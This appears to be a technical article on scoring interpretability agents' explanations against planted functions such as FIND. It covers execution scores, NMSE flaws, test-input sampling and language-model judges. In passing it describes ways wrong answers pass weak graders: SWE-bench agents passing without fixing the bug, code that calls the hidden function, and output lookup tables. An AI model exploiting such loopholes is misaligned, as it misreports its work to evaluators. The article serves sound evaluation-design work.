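# Scoring agent-generated explanations against known ground-truth mechanisms

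## What is scored, and what counts as the right answer

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute. For years, researchers did most of it by hand, picking one piece of a network, feeding it inputs, watching how it responded and writing down what it seemed to do. Language models now do some of this work. An *interpretability agent* is a language model that chooses its own experiments on a system and then writes an explanation of it. The system can be a single artificial neuron, a larger piece of a network, or a small program that stands in for one. Whether the explanation is judged correct depends a good deal on what counts as the right answer.

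### How an agent arrives at an explanation

The agent queries the system, observes the outputs, revises its guess and, after some number of rounds, reports its explanation. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) prints two complete dialogues in which the language model GPT-4 follows this process. In one, the system is a function that takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1, with high numbers for words to do with road transport. GPT-4 isn't told this and can only run the function on words it picks. It first tries cat, dog, fish, tree, car and house. Car gets 0.98 and the rest get close to zero. It then tries a mix of emotions and vehicles, and bicycle gets 0.41 while airplane gets almost nothing. GPT-4 now suspects transport, tries train (0.13), bus (0.98) and boat (near zero), and narrows its guess to ground vehicles. It checks that guess with motorcycle, scooter,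 helicopter, submarine and spaceship, then reports that the function is selective for ground transportation vehicles.

GPT-4 does less well in the other dialogue, where the function takes a number and its output falls from 9.7 to 0.7 as the input rises through a narrow band around 6. GPT-4 ran the function on every integer from −50 to 50, so its own data included the drop (8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7). But it reported a drop between −6 and 0, and wrote code that drops there. An agent can run sensible experiments and still report the wrong result, which is one reason to score the report itself.

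Later agents follow much the same loop with stricter stages. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built one that writes a hypothesis about a network component and tests it by intervening on that component. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent is given the refuted claim at the start of the next round. Letting the model choose its own queries seems to help. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) reports that models got better at reverse-engineering a black box when they could choose what to try than when they only received observations, although they still fell short of Bayesian inference, the standard statistical method for updating on evidence.

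### Why researchers plant the answer

Gordon (2024) explains in *AI agents help explain other AI systems* that researchers have no true label to check a description of a real neuron against, because the neuron was produced by training and not written by a person. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) add in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that an agent's explanations are open-ended and vary from run to run, and that two equally valid explanations can differ in framing or level of abstraction. Published explanations by human experts can serve as a substitute for true labels, but they can be incomplete, and they may have been in the agent's training data.

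Researchers can avoid this problem by building the system before explaining it. A *planted function* is a function or mechanism that researchers built, so they know its true rule. The *reference* is the true answer they score an explanation against, and it can be code, a description or a list of components.

FIND (Function Interpretation and Description) is a collection of 2,275 planted functions and the main example in what follows. The numeric functions are school-mathematics formulas, such as a line, an absolute value or a sine wave. Some have added noise, and some have a stretch of the domain where other values replace the normal ones. The string functions perform operations such as reversing a word ("apple" becomes "elppa"), and 70 percent of them chain simpler operations. The remaining 275 are synthetic neural modules, which imitate pieces of a language model. Schwettmann and colleagues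 made these by giving Vicuna-13B, an openly available language model, written instructions for producing the outputs. An entity module returns a high number for words that belong with some concept, as in the road transport case. A relation module applies a factual rule, such as gemstone to color.

What the agent has to hand in differs by type:

| Type of function | Number | What the agent writes |
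|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | description, domain, code |
| String | 1,000 | description, code |
| Entity module | 200 (140 with one concept, 60 with two) | description |
| Relation module | 75 | description, domain |

The "domain" entry is where the agent should say whether the function behaves differently on some part of its inputs, and on which part.

The benchmark *Pando* (2026) plants a rule more deeply than FIND does. It fine-tunes language models to follow a decision tree, a branching series of checks on the input, so that the rule sits in the model's weights. It then scores an agent on how often the agent correctly predicts the model's decision on inputs it has not seen.

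### The running example

One relation module from FIND will serve throughout: country to capital, except in South America, where the output is undefined. Written out,

f(x) = the capital of x, if x is a country outside South America;
f(x) = "undefined", if x is a country in South America.

So Japan gives Tokyo and Peru gives "undefined", which is an ordinary output here and does not signal a crash. The South American countries form the *exception region*, the part of a function's inputs on which its main rule does not hold. Under the full instruction to Vicuna, any input that is not a country, such as banana, also gets "undefined", though the short statement of the rule omits this.

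The exception is easy to miss because South America has only twelve of the world's roughly 195 countries. An agent that tried ten countries at random would have a slightly better than even chance of missing all twelve, and it would then report a plain lookup of capitals.

### Three standards of correctness

An explanation can be right in at least three senses.

An explanation can match the true mechanism f by giving the *same outputs*. If one writes the explanation as a rule g, then g(x) = f(x) for every input x. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) calls this functional equivalence and classes it as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, since infinitely many algorithms produce any given set of outputs. Nobody can fully check it on an unlimited range of numbers or strings, and Yanofsky (2010) points out in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* that no general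 procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function. Evaluators therefore use a finite sample of inputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define behavioral interpretability with the same limit, as the study of a model through its input-output pairs on a finite test set.

An explanation can count as correct if it has the same meaning as the reference description. A grader can apply this standard directly to the text, without running anything.

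Or the explanation can describe the *same steps* that the system carries out internally. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that examines those internal computations.

Yanofsky illustrates the difference with mergesort and quicksort, two algorithms that put a list in order. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, mergesort cuts it into halves (3, 1 and 4, 2), sorts each half (1, 3 and 2, 4), and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Quicksort picks one item, say the 3, puts the smaller items on one side (1, 2) and the larger on the other (4), and then does the same on each side. Both return 1, 2, 3, 4, and they return the same result as each other for every other list of numbers. But on this list, only mergesort ever holds the pair 2, 4 in memory.

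Suppose researchers planted quicksort, and the reference description is "sorts a list in ascending order". One agent reports exactly that sentence, and another reports that the program sorts by merging halves. If the grader scores outputs, both reports get full marks. If the grader scores steps, the second report is false, while the first makes no claim about steps. If the grader scores meaning, the first report is a perfect match, and the grader has to decide how to score the second, which adds a wrong detail to the right answer. If the second agent could only feed in lists and read the results, its claim about merging was a guess.

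Neural networks can also produce the same answers by different mechanisms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) studied the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six ways to do it, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so accuracy does not show which ones sort and which ones count, but their internal representations do. On a measure of how hard it is to tell two groups of networks apart by those representations, the sorting designs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting designs.

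For trained networks, more than one explanation may meet the same-steps standard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and checked every candidate explanation. Many different sub-networks reproduced the behavior perfectly, and two rival algorithms for the internal computation both got perfect scores on the causal test. Planting a mechanism helps because the builders know which steps they intended, but it probably does not rule out a rival account that passes the same tests.

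FIND gives agents only inputs and outputs, so it scores their explanations on outputs and meaning, not on the steps in between. These two scores can differ because Vicuna, which runs the relation modules, follows its instructions imperfectly. When Schwettmann and colleagues checked those modules against known facts, 91.2 percent of the answers were correct. A description with exactly the same meaning as the reference could therefore still mispredict about one output in eleven.

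### Who writes the reference

That last case leaves it unclear whether the true rule of a neural module is the instruction that Vicuna received or what Vicuna does with it. The road transport function gave 0.13 for train and 0.41 for bicycle. A careful agent might report "motor vehicles on roads, and bicycles to some extent", which fits the observed outputs better than the official label, but a grader using that label could well mark it down.

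The level of detail is a choice too. Each of these is a true description of the running example:

- It returns the capital of a country, except in South America, where it returns "undefined".
- It returns the capital of a country, but "undefined" for Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Guyana, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela.
- It returns the capital if the input is a country outside South America, and "undefined" for anything else at all.

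Only the last of the three covers banana. The list of twelve agrees with "South America" on every country, but its writer seems to have missed the pattern. If one of the three is the reference, a grader who compares meanings has to decide whether the other two lose marks.

In FIND, a language model made some of these choices. Schwettmann and colleagues needed true descriptions of every string function and neural module to train the evaluator for their prediction tests, which require picking out a function's real behavior using only a description. They showed GPT-4 the code of each function and had it write the description. GPT-4 was also the strongest agent they tested. The evaluator was therefore trained on GPT-4's phrasing and later scored GPT-4's reports, so it is unclear whether the shared phrasing helped GPT-4's scores. The wording of a reference can also change when another paper reports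 it. FIND labels one function "road transport", while Gordon, describing what looks like the same function, gives the reference as "selective for ground transportation", which would also include trains.

Some researchers fix the level of detail in advance. For 84 small networks with known internals, Khan and colleagues wrote two references by hand for each component. One is a tag from a list of five general roles, and the other is a note on what the component does in that task. The two are scored separately, which shows when an agent gets the tag right but the note wrong. Scoring claims about internal steps also requires deciding when two programs count as the same algorithm, and people disagree about that. Yanofsky calls the decision subjective. According to *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), it depends on purpose, so two programs may be the same algorithm to someone who programs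 full-size computers but different ones to someone who programs cell phones.

### From answer to score

Suppose an agent has studied the running example and reports "maps countries to their capitals". Five decisions turn that sentence into a number.

The evaluator fixes the reference, here the rule with its exception. The evaluator should then choose *held-out inputs* for the test, meaning inputs that are not drawn from the agent's own experiments. For a relation with an exception, Schwettmann and colleagues use ten test cases and take two of them from the exception region, for instance Peru and Argentina. Testing only ten European countries would have hidden the agent's omission.

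The evaluator then compares the agent's explanation with the true function. If the agent wrote code, the evaluator can run both on the same inputs. If it wrote only text, a *judge* (a language model that reads the explanation and the reference) can grade how well the two agree, or a prediction test can measure how much the text helps a reader predict the function's behavior. This agent's rule gives the same output as the function on eight of the ten inputs.

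Whether eight out of ten counts as a success depends on the threshold. The agent passes under a 75 percent cutoff but gets zero under an all-or-nothing rule. FIND counts an explanation of a numeric function as successful if its normalized error is below 0.1, and it requires exact matches for the code of string functions.

Finally, the evaluator averages the scores over many functions, and people usually quote this average. Schwettmann and colleagues report that their best agent failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. An agent that misses every exception could have much the same average as one that gets the main rule wrong half the time.

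## Running the agent's code on held-out inputs

When an explanation includes a program, the evaluator can check it without interpreting any prose. To compute an *execution score*, the evaluator runs the agent's code and the true function on the same inputs and compares the outputs. FIND does this for its numeric and string functions. Two evaluators who use the same inputs and the same threshold will get the same score, which is an advantage over grading text. But the score depends heavily on both choices. For example, GPT-4's code for the function that falls near 6 puts the fall in the wrong place, yet it still passes under FIND's rule.

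### The procedure

The evaluator first extracts the program from the report. FIND instructs the agent to put the program under a CODE label, so a script can extract whatever follows the label.

The evaluator then runs the program in a separate process with a time limit and no access to the network or other files, because code from a language model may loop forever or damage the machine. Isolation also prevents the program from calling the planted function. Each FIND function is a Python script that the agent calls by name during its experiments. If that script were still accessible during scoring, a one-line program could call it and match the true function everywhere without explaining how it works.

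The test inputs should be held out. A program that listed the 101 answers GPT-4 had already seen would be perfect on those inputs but have no answer at 73.5. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, the test cases for list-processing programs likewise exclude every input-output pair the model had observed. That paper's "functional evaluation" resembles an execution score, but no code runs. The model predicts the output for each new input directly from its observations, and the score is the share of correct predictions. This measures how well the model can imitate the function, and there is no written explanation to test.

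Finally, the evaluator compares the outputs and applies the threshold.

### Code that does not run

Some reports contain no code, and some contain code that crashes or never finishes. Schwettmann and colleagues do not specify how FIND counts these cases, and the choice can greatly change a score. Suppose an agent submits working code for 40 of 100 functions, and 30 of the 40 programs are right. The agent scores 30 percent if missing or broken code counts as a failure, and 75 percent if the evaluator drops the other 60 functions.

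Counting missing or crashed programs as failures seems better than excluding them. The task was to explain all 100 functions, and excluding failures favors an agent that writes code only for the easy ones. A timeout should also count as a failure, provided the limit is generous relative to the true function's running time. The evaluator should also publish how many programs were missing, crashed or timed out, because a report with a typo in its code may still describe the function correctly.

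If a program crashes on only some inputs, exact matching can count each crash as one mismatch. A numeric error score can't be computed for those inputs because there is no output to subtract from the true value. The simplest rule in that case is to fail the whole program if it crashes on any input where the true function has a value.

The true function can also fail on some inputs. FIND's numeric functions include √x and 1/x, and the test range includes negative numbers and zero. Depending on the library, Python either stops with an error at √−4 or returns NaN ("not a number"). One NaN turns an ordinary average into NaN, which is never below a threshold, so even a perfect answer would fail. The evaluator can exclude these inputs or count a match when both programs fail on them.

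### Squared error for numeric functions

For numeric functions, FIND uses the *normalized mean squared error* (NMSE). With f for the true function and g for the agent's code, it is

NMSE = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²],

where E is the average over inputs from −128 to 128. An explanation succeeds if its NMSE is below 0.1. The division removes the effect of scale, so multiplying both functions by 1,000 leaves the score unchanged.

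Because NMSE squares the errors, the cutoff of 0.1 allows a typical error as large as about 32 percent of the typical size of f (the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32). For example, code that returns 1.3 times the right answer everywhere has an NMSE of 0.09 and passes.

GPT-4's misplaced drop shows what this allows. The true function is

f(x) = 5.2 − 4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)),

a smooth step that is steepest at 5.7. GPT-4's code makes the same descent between −6 and 0. Between −6 and 6 the two functions differ by as much as 9. But that stretch is less than 5 percent of the range, and the NMSE comes to about 0.04 (own arithmetic, like the other worked figures below). If the evaluator tested only inputs from −6 to 8, where the drop and the error are, the NMSE would be about 0.49.

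#### What to divide by

The denominator E[f(x)²] is large whenever f stays far from zero, even if f hardly varies. Take f(x) = 30 + sin(x) and an agent that reports the constant g(x) = 30. The error is sin(x), whose square averages about 0.5. The square of f averages about 900.5. So

NMSE ≈ 0.5 / 900.5 ≈ 0.0006,

and the answer passes easily, although it misses the wave, which is the only thing that the function does apart from sitting at 30.

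A constant answer equal to the mean of f has an NMSE of variance / (variance + mean²), which is below 0.1 whenever the mean is more than three standard deviations from zero. For a sine wave of height 1, that means an offset of more than about 2.1 in either direction. Schwettmann and colleagues draw the offsets of their numeric functions as whole numbers between −30 and 30, and 56 of those 61 values are far enough from zero for a constant answer to score below 0.1 on this sine wave.

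Dividing by the variance of f instead would fix this. The variance measures how much f varies around its average, so adding 30 to the function makes no difference. The constant answer then scores 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, a clear failure. One minus this ratio is R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for. GPT-4's misplaced drop would score just over 0.10 and narrowly fail. Constant functions, which FIND includes, have zero variance, so they need a separate rule, such as a maximum percentage error.

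#### Small regions and large values

Changing the denominator does not help with exceptions. In 15 percent of its basic numeric functions, FIND replaces the normal values on part of the input range with noise close to the function's mean. The replaced part can be an interval of length 5 to 20.

Let f(x) = |x|, except that f(x) = 64 between 20 and 30, where 64 is the mean of |x| over the range. An agent that misses the interval writes g(x) = |x|. Its code is right on 96 percent of the range. Inside the interval it is off by between 34 and 44. Averaged over the whole range, the squared error is about 60, against a mean square of about 5,600 for f, so

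NMSE ≈ 60 / 5,600 ≈ 0.01.

The code passes. It would also pass, with a score of about 0.05, if the denominator were the variance. The choice of interval did not make the test unusually easy. Even the longest interval, length 20, placed where ignoring it adds the most error (−10 to 10), gives an NMSE of only 0.047. FIND also replaces values everywhere above or below some point, and ignoring those replacements adds more error. If the function returned 64 for all inputs above 20, the NMSE would be 0.101, and the code would narrowly fail.

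Squaring also gives most of the weight to the largest values of f. For f(x) = x², the inner half of the range, from −64 to 64, contributes only 1/32 of the mean square. A program that returns 0 in that half and is correct elsewhere has an NMSE of 0.03, so it passes despite being wrong on half of all inputs.

A separate score for each region would expose both errors. On the interval from 20 to 30 alone, the agent that wrote |x| has an NMSE of about 0.37. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest a related extension to FIND that would test directly whether an agent can identify the corrupted part of the domain. Although the threshold is lenient, even GPT-4's code passed on only a third of the numeric functions.

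#### Noise and approximations

A strict evaluator can also fail good answers. Another 15 percent of FIND's basic numeric functions add random noise to every output. If the evaluator compares the agent's code with these noisy outputs, even the exact underlying formula shows some error, so the fair comparison is with the formula's outputs before noise is added.

Some numeric functions are small neural networks that Schwettmann and colleagues trained to approximate a formula. The training inputs were between −100 and 100, but the test range runs from −128 to 128, so about 22 percent of it lies outside the training range. These networks consist of straight-line pieces, so one trained on a sine wave will eventually continue in a straight line. An agent that correctly identified the sine could lose marks there if the evaluator uses the network as the reference. Using the formula instead could penalize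 an agent that described the straight line.

### Exact matching for string functions

For functions that output strings, FIND runs the agent's code and the true function on ten test strings and checks whether each pair of outputs matches exactly. It doesn't measure how close a wrong output is to the right one. If the function reverses words, the output for "apple" must be "elppa", so "elpa" counts as a mismatch despite being only one letter short.

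Schwettmann and colleagues do not state whether all ten outputs must match, though they suggest it by calling the check a "binary test" and describing one success indicator per function. The score could also be an average of the individual matches. The 23 percent success rate of GPT-4's code on string functions could therefore mean that 23 percent of the programs were right on every test string, or that 23 percent of all outputs matched. Whether to give credit for a partly correct program is a separate choice, but readers need to know which rule produced the number.

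Assume that all ten must match. If the code is wrong on a share p of inputs, and the evaluator draws the test inputs at random and independently, each input gives a match with probability 1 − p. The code passes all ten with probability

(1 − p)^10.

The table gives this chance for several values of p, with 100 test inputs for comparison.

| Share of inputs on which the code is wrong | Chance of passing 10 tests | Chance of passing 100 tests |
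|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.35 | below 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.03 | practically 0 |

Ten strings are enough to catch a badly wrong program, but a program that fails on one input in twenty will usually pass. The evaluator needs 59 inputs to bring that program's chance of passing below 5 percent, and 299 for a program that fails on one input in a hundred.

The country function is an example of how such a p arises. Suppose an agent wrote it as code, with a table of all 195 capitals and no exception. The code is wrong on the twelve South American countries, so p is about 0.06, and it passes ten random tests with probability 0.53. An agent that explores at random is about as likely to miss the exception in its ten experiments. If both the agent and the evaluator sample this way, then in more than a quarter of cases the agent misses the exception and the evaluator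 marks the code as correct.

### Choosing the inputs

More inputs help, but a handful of well-chosen ones can do better than a hundred random ones.

*Uniform sampling* gives every input in the range the same chance of being tested, so the share of mismatches estimates how often the code is wrong on that range. However, it can miss rare exceptions. The spacing of the inputs also matters. For example, sin(2πx) is zero at every integer, so a test on integers alone can't distinguish it from a function that always returns zero.

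*Boundary cases* are inputs where a rule is likely to change or break. For numbers, they include zero, the ends of the range, and the points just inside and outside an interval. For strings, they include the empty string and a single letter. One of FIND's string operations moves the last letter forward in the alphabet, so "abc" becomes "abd". A word ending in z is a boundary case for that operation, and a test set of ten ordinary English words may well not include one.

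*Stratified sampling* divides the inputs into regions and draws some from each. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) proposes a method for checking code from language models that starts this way, by splitting the possible inputs into categories based on the specification and generating test inputs from them. With a planted function, the evaluator already knows the categories. For |x| with the replaced interval, a sensible test set would include inputs below 20, between 20 and 30, and above 30, with a few close to each edge. The evaluator should report results for each region separately. If half of the test inputs come from an exception that covers 4 percent of the range, the combined average no longer estimates how often the code is wrong.

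Strata also help when most inputs never trigger the rule. If a function replaces every "a" with "b", code that returns its input unchanged is right on "hello", "stone" and every other word without an "a". The test set needs enough words containing "a" to reveal the error.

*Adversarial search* looks for a counterexample, an input on which the two programs differ. The evaluator can compare the conditions in both programs and test inputs where they disagree, or let a search program try thousands of inputs. This is the best way to find a rare error, but it is a poor basis for a pass mark. If the agent reports an interval as 20.1 to 30 instead of 20 to 30, the answer is good, yet 20.05 is an easy counterexample. It is more useful to report where the programs differ and how much of the range is affected.

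#### Lessons from weak tests in code benchmarks

Test inputs have long been a problem for programming-agent benchmarks. The best documented case is SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real bug report from a software project and runs the project's own tests on its fix. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task that involved fixing how a curve-fitting function handled missing data. The test covered only points missing both x and y, so a wrong fix passed. Citing earlier work, the paper reports that agents can pass without solving the problem on 5.3 percent of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset, and 7.7 percent in Lite, another subset.

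Other audits found similar error rates. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on the Verified set in which an average of 7.8 percent of the fixes that passed were wrong. A manual audit of 251 fixes from a single GPT-4 agent found that 12.75 percent were wrong but still passed. Tests written by competent programmers can therefore regularly let some wrong answers through, though these rates do not carry over to FIND, where the programs are far shorter.

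According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), the problem arises because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not to separate right fixes from wrong ones. Its remedy is to have a language model write plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, and then to generate new tests that those fixes fail. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes a wider shift among researchers, who used to judge a test set by how much of the code it ran and now increasingly ask whether it can distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

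An evaluator of interpretability agents can use this directly. Before scoring any agent, the evaluator can write the wrong answers an agent is likely to give, such as the main rule without its exception, the right shape in the wrong place, or a constant at the function's average, and run the test on each. FIND's numeric test would pass the constant 30 for 30 + sin(x), which would be enough to reveal the problem with the denominator.

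Evaluators should also check whether the scorer wrongly fails correct code. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports how often each testing method does this, along with how often it catches bugs. In execution scoring, a trailing space in a string or a rounding difference in the ninth decimal place can cause these errors. Rewriting the true function independently and scoring the rewrite as if an agent had submitted it would expose most of them.

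#### A planted function can answer any test

For software projects like those in SWE-bench, somebody has to work out the correct result for each test. A planted function supplies the correct output for any input, so the evaluator can generate unlimited tests. Running two programs on the same inputs to find differences is called *differential testing*, and here the planted function is correct by definition.

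*Property-based testing* automates much of this. The tester states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool such as QuickCheck or Hypothesis generates many inputs to look for one that violates it. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) uses a language-model agent to find bugs this way in packages across the Python ecosystem. For a planted function, the natural property is g(x) = f(x). FIND's formulas and string operations run in a fraction of a second, so the tester has little reason to stop at ten inputs. The neural modules take longer to test because every output requires a call to Vicuna.

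### Why passing does not prove equivalence

If the code matches the mechanism on every held-out input, the result puts an upper limit on the code's error rate. It can't show that the code is correct on all inputs, however many are tested, because a table of the test answers would also pass and could be wrong everywhere else. If the evaluator draws ten inputs at random and all ten match, the 95 percent confidence bound still allows the code to be wrong on up to 26 percent of inputs. With 100 matches out of 100, the bound falls to about 3 percent. Both figures hold only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.

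In special cases, running the code can prove that the agent's function g matches the true function f. If the domain is finite and small, like the 195 countries, the evaluator can run every input. For some families of formulas, a few points are enough. If f and g are both polynomials of degree at most d and they agree at d + 1 different points, they are the same polynomial, because otherwise their difference would have more roots than its degree allows. But the evaluator must first establish that g is such a polynomial, which requires reading the code as well as running it.

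### What an execution score leaves out

Some planted functions have no short program for the agent to write. The road transport module, for example, asks Vicuna whether a word such as bicycle or train is related to road transport, and the word's score is the probability that Vicuna assigns to answering 1 rather than 0. The module's script is short only because it sends the question to Vicuna. An agent without that model would have to list words and guess their values, and its score would depend more on the length of the list than on whether it had found the concept. For this module, FIND scores only the description, as it does for relations such as gemstone to color, where a program would be mostly a table of facts.

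An execution score also doesn't measure whether a person could use the explanation. For example, a program can join the 101 outputs that GPT-4 collected between −50 and 50 with straight lines, and repeat the last value beyond each end. For the function that drops near 6, this program has an NMSE below 0.001, far better than the code GPT-4 wrote, but a reader would have to plot it to learn anything from it. FIND's instructions ask for "a good simple description", but the numeric score doesn't measure simplicity. The score also depends only on the code, so an agent could get the same score even if the prose next to the code were wrong.

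Asking for code may change how well the agent investigates. In an experiment in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, GPT-4o stopped after every five queries to write its current hypothesis as a Python program. Its score on list-processing functions fell to 19.2, from 43.4 when it wrote no interim hypotheses. On formal languages, which are rules for which strings of letters are allowed, the score fell slightly, from 24.1 to 22.8, and on equations it rose from 34.8 to 39.9. For the lists, a language model graded the final written hypothesis and nobody ran the interim programs, so bugs in them could not have lowered the score directly. FIND asks for code only at the end of an investigation, where the effect is probably smaller, but an agent that knows it must submit a program may still favor hypotheses that are easy to program.

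## Language-model judges that compare descriptions

An agent that studies the road transport module might describe it as "selective for ground transportation vehicles". The evaluator can't run that description as a program, but can ask a language model to judge how well it agrees with the reference. The judge can also assess things that an execution score doesn't measure, such as whether an explanation is needlessly complicated or makes a false claim about internal steps. But the judge's grade depends on the model, the instructions and the wording of both descriptions, so the evaluator has to test the judge before using it to test agents.

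### What the judge receives and returns

The judge receives the reference, the agent's description and a *rubric*, which lists the criteria and how to score them. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* uses a common form of prompt that gives the true rule, the agent's answer and criteria worth ten points in total, in that order. The judge, a version of GPT-4o, must explain its judgment and put one number in a marked block so that a script can extract it.

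The simplest rubric is a yes/no question. Suppose an agent describes the running example as "maps countries to their capitals". A judge asked whether this specifies the same function as the ground-truth description should answer no, because the two differ on Peru. If asked only whether the agent found the function's main behavior, the judge should answer yes. Both questions are reasonable, but readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing which one the judge answered.

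A graded rubric lets the judge give this answer partial credit. But without further instructions, one judge may take off one point for the missing exception and another five. The rubric can assign the points in advance, for instance six for the capital rule, two for saying that South America is different, and two for the output there. The agent's answer then earns six.

Average scores are harder to interpret when the judge gives grades instead of yes/no verdicts. An average of 5 out of 10 can come from an agent that gets every function half right, or from one that gets half of them completely right and the rest completely wrong. With yes/no verdicts, the average is the share of descriptions that the judge accepted.

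### Points for correctness and simplicity

The black-box study uses different rubrics for list-processing programs and for formal languages:

| Criterion | Programs | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the examples | not scored | 3 |
| Gets the program or rule right | 5 | 5 |
| Is simple, with no unused parts | 5 | 2 |

For programs, the correctness criterion also covers whether the answer manipulates the variables "in the same way" as the true program. A judge applying it could mark down an agent for describing mergesort when the planted program is quicksort, even though both sort every list correctly. The grade therefore combines whether the outputs match with whether the steps match.

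A long table of memorized outputs can score well on execution, and the simplicity points help correct for this. But the program rubric awards these points whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the true program returns the third number in a list, and an agent reports that it returns the first. The answer is wrong but as simple as the truth, so it earns 5 out of 10 if the rubric is read literally. A correct answer full of unnecessary steps might not earn much more.

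The formal-language rubric closes this gap with an instruction to the judge to give no simplicity points to a completely incorrect rule. But a rule that is too broad can still score well. If the true language is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, an agent might report "any number of As, then any number of Bs". That rule can produce every example from the true language, which is worth 3 points, and because it isn't completely incorrect, it can also earn 2 for simplicity. It can therefore have 5 points before the judge considers whether it is right. The judge can't detect that the rule is too broad from the examples alone, because they include no strings that the language forbids.

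The judge does not seem to have applied either rubric literally. The paper counts an answer as a failure if it scored below 2. In one failure it prints, the program returns the third number in a list, but the model reported that the program sorts the list first and then returns the third number. Given 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51, the true program returns 5 and the model's version returns 51. The answer has only one unnecessary step, but a score below 2 means the judge gave it almost no credit for simplicity. In another failure, the language consists of strings repeated three times, and the model reported that the strings repeat patterns of A and B in ways that may vary. Taken literally, that description covers every example and deserves 3 points. Both low grades seem sensible, but they don't follow from the written criteria, so a reader can't tell from the rubric what a given score means.

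The rubric may also have affected one of the paper's findings. Two human experts sorted 20 failures from each task type by cause, and 17 of the 20 program failures were overcomplicated answers. But a simple wrong program could earn up to 5 points, in which case it would not count as a failure and the experts would not see it. For formal languages, where the rubric doesn't award those points, 8 of the 20 failures were overcomplicated and 11 overlooked evidence. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the rubric is only one possible reason for the difference.

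The judge also returns only a total score. Half of the points for programs are for simplicity, so the fall in GPT-4o's score when it had to write interim Python code could mean that its final answers were less accurate, more complicated, or both. Separate scores for each criterion would show which. For programs, the evaluator could also turn the answer into code, run it to score correctness, and use the judge only for simplicity.

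The paper does not compare the judge's grades with human ones. The two experts looked only at answers that the judge had scored below 2, so they could not have found wrong answers with high scores. The paper does compare the grades with GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting outputs for new inputs. As the systems became more complex, the two measures followed similar trends for programs but diverged for the harder formal languages. The prediction task involves no written hypothesis, so the divergence doesn't show which measure is wrong.

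### FIND's trial of direct grading

Schwettmann and colleagues tried having GPT-4 grade how well an agent's description matched the true one. GPT-4 could do this but missed small differences. It judged that "selective for inputs related to transportation" and "selective for inputs related to road transportation" described the same function. It also rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to a version of that rule with an exception for South America.

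The transportation verdict is clearly wrong. The road transport module returned almost zero for boat and airplane, while a reader of the broader description would expect high values for both. FIND also has separate functions for transport, road transport, rail transport and air transport. If a judge accepts the general term for each specific one, an agent could answer "transportation" for all four and get full marks.

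GPT-4's answer about capitals is easier to defend because the two rules differ on only twelve countries and so are highly similar. But a grade for overall similarity can't show whether the agent found the exception. A better rubric would include a question about the exception, such as "Does the description say that South American countries give a different output?"

Schwettmann and colleagues used prediction tests, with a model they had trained for the purpose, because test cases can target differences of this kind. Their evidence against direct grading is thin, since they give two examples and no error rate, and they used a model from 2023. Current models may well notice both differences, especially if prompted to look for exceptions. An evaluator can check this with the model and rubric they plan to use for grading.

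### Testing a judge with altered references

Planted functions make this check cheap, because the evaluator has the true description and can damage it in known ways. For the running example, a basic set might be:

| Change to the reference | Description for the judge | What a good judge does |
|---|---|---|
| New wording only | Gives each country's capital city, but "undefined" for South American countries | Gives full marks |
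| Wrong main rule | Returns a country's official language, except in South America, where it returns "undefined" | Rejects it or gives a very low grade |
| Clause removed | Returns the capital of a country | Grades it below the true description |
| Clause added | Returns the capital of a country, except in South America and Asia, where it returns "undefined" | Grades it below the true description |

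The wrong rule should keep most of the original words, as it does here, because a judge could reject "reverses the letters of a word" just by noticing that the texts have nothing in common. The added clause should also be false of the function. A clause about banana would not work, because it is true of the function and only missing from the short reference.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, applied the same idea to numerical scores for explanations of neurons. Such an explanation names a concept, and a good one should fit the inputs that activate the neuron and no others. In their example, a neuron responds to pets, and the test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They compare three scores:

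- *Recall* is the share of activating images that fit the explanation. "Pet" and "animal" both score 1, so recall can't detect an explanation that is too broad.
- *Precision* is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron. "Dog", "cat" and "pet" all score 1, so precision can't detect one that is too narrow.
- *Intersection over union* is the number of images that both fit and activate, divided by the number that do either. Only "pet" scores 1.

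Oikarinen and colleagues test scores on a larger scale, starting with the correct labels for which inputs contain the concept. In one test they randomly remove about half of the positive labels, and in the other they about double the number by adding positive labels to random inputs. A score passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90 percent of neurons in both tests. Only 5 of the 18 scoring methods they tried passed. These methods are formulas, not language models, so their failure rate doesn't show how often judges would fail. But removing a clause from a description, or adding one, tests a judge for much the same errors.

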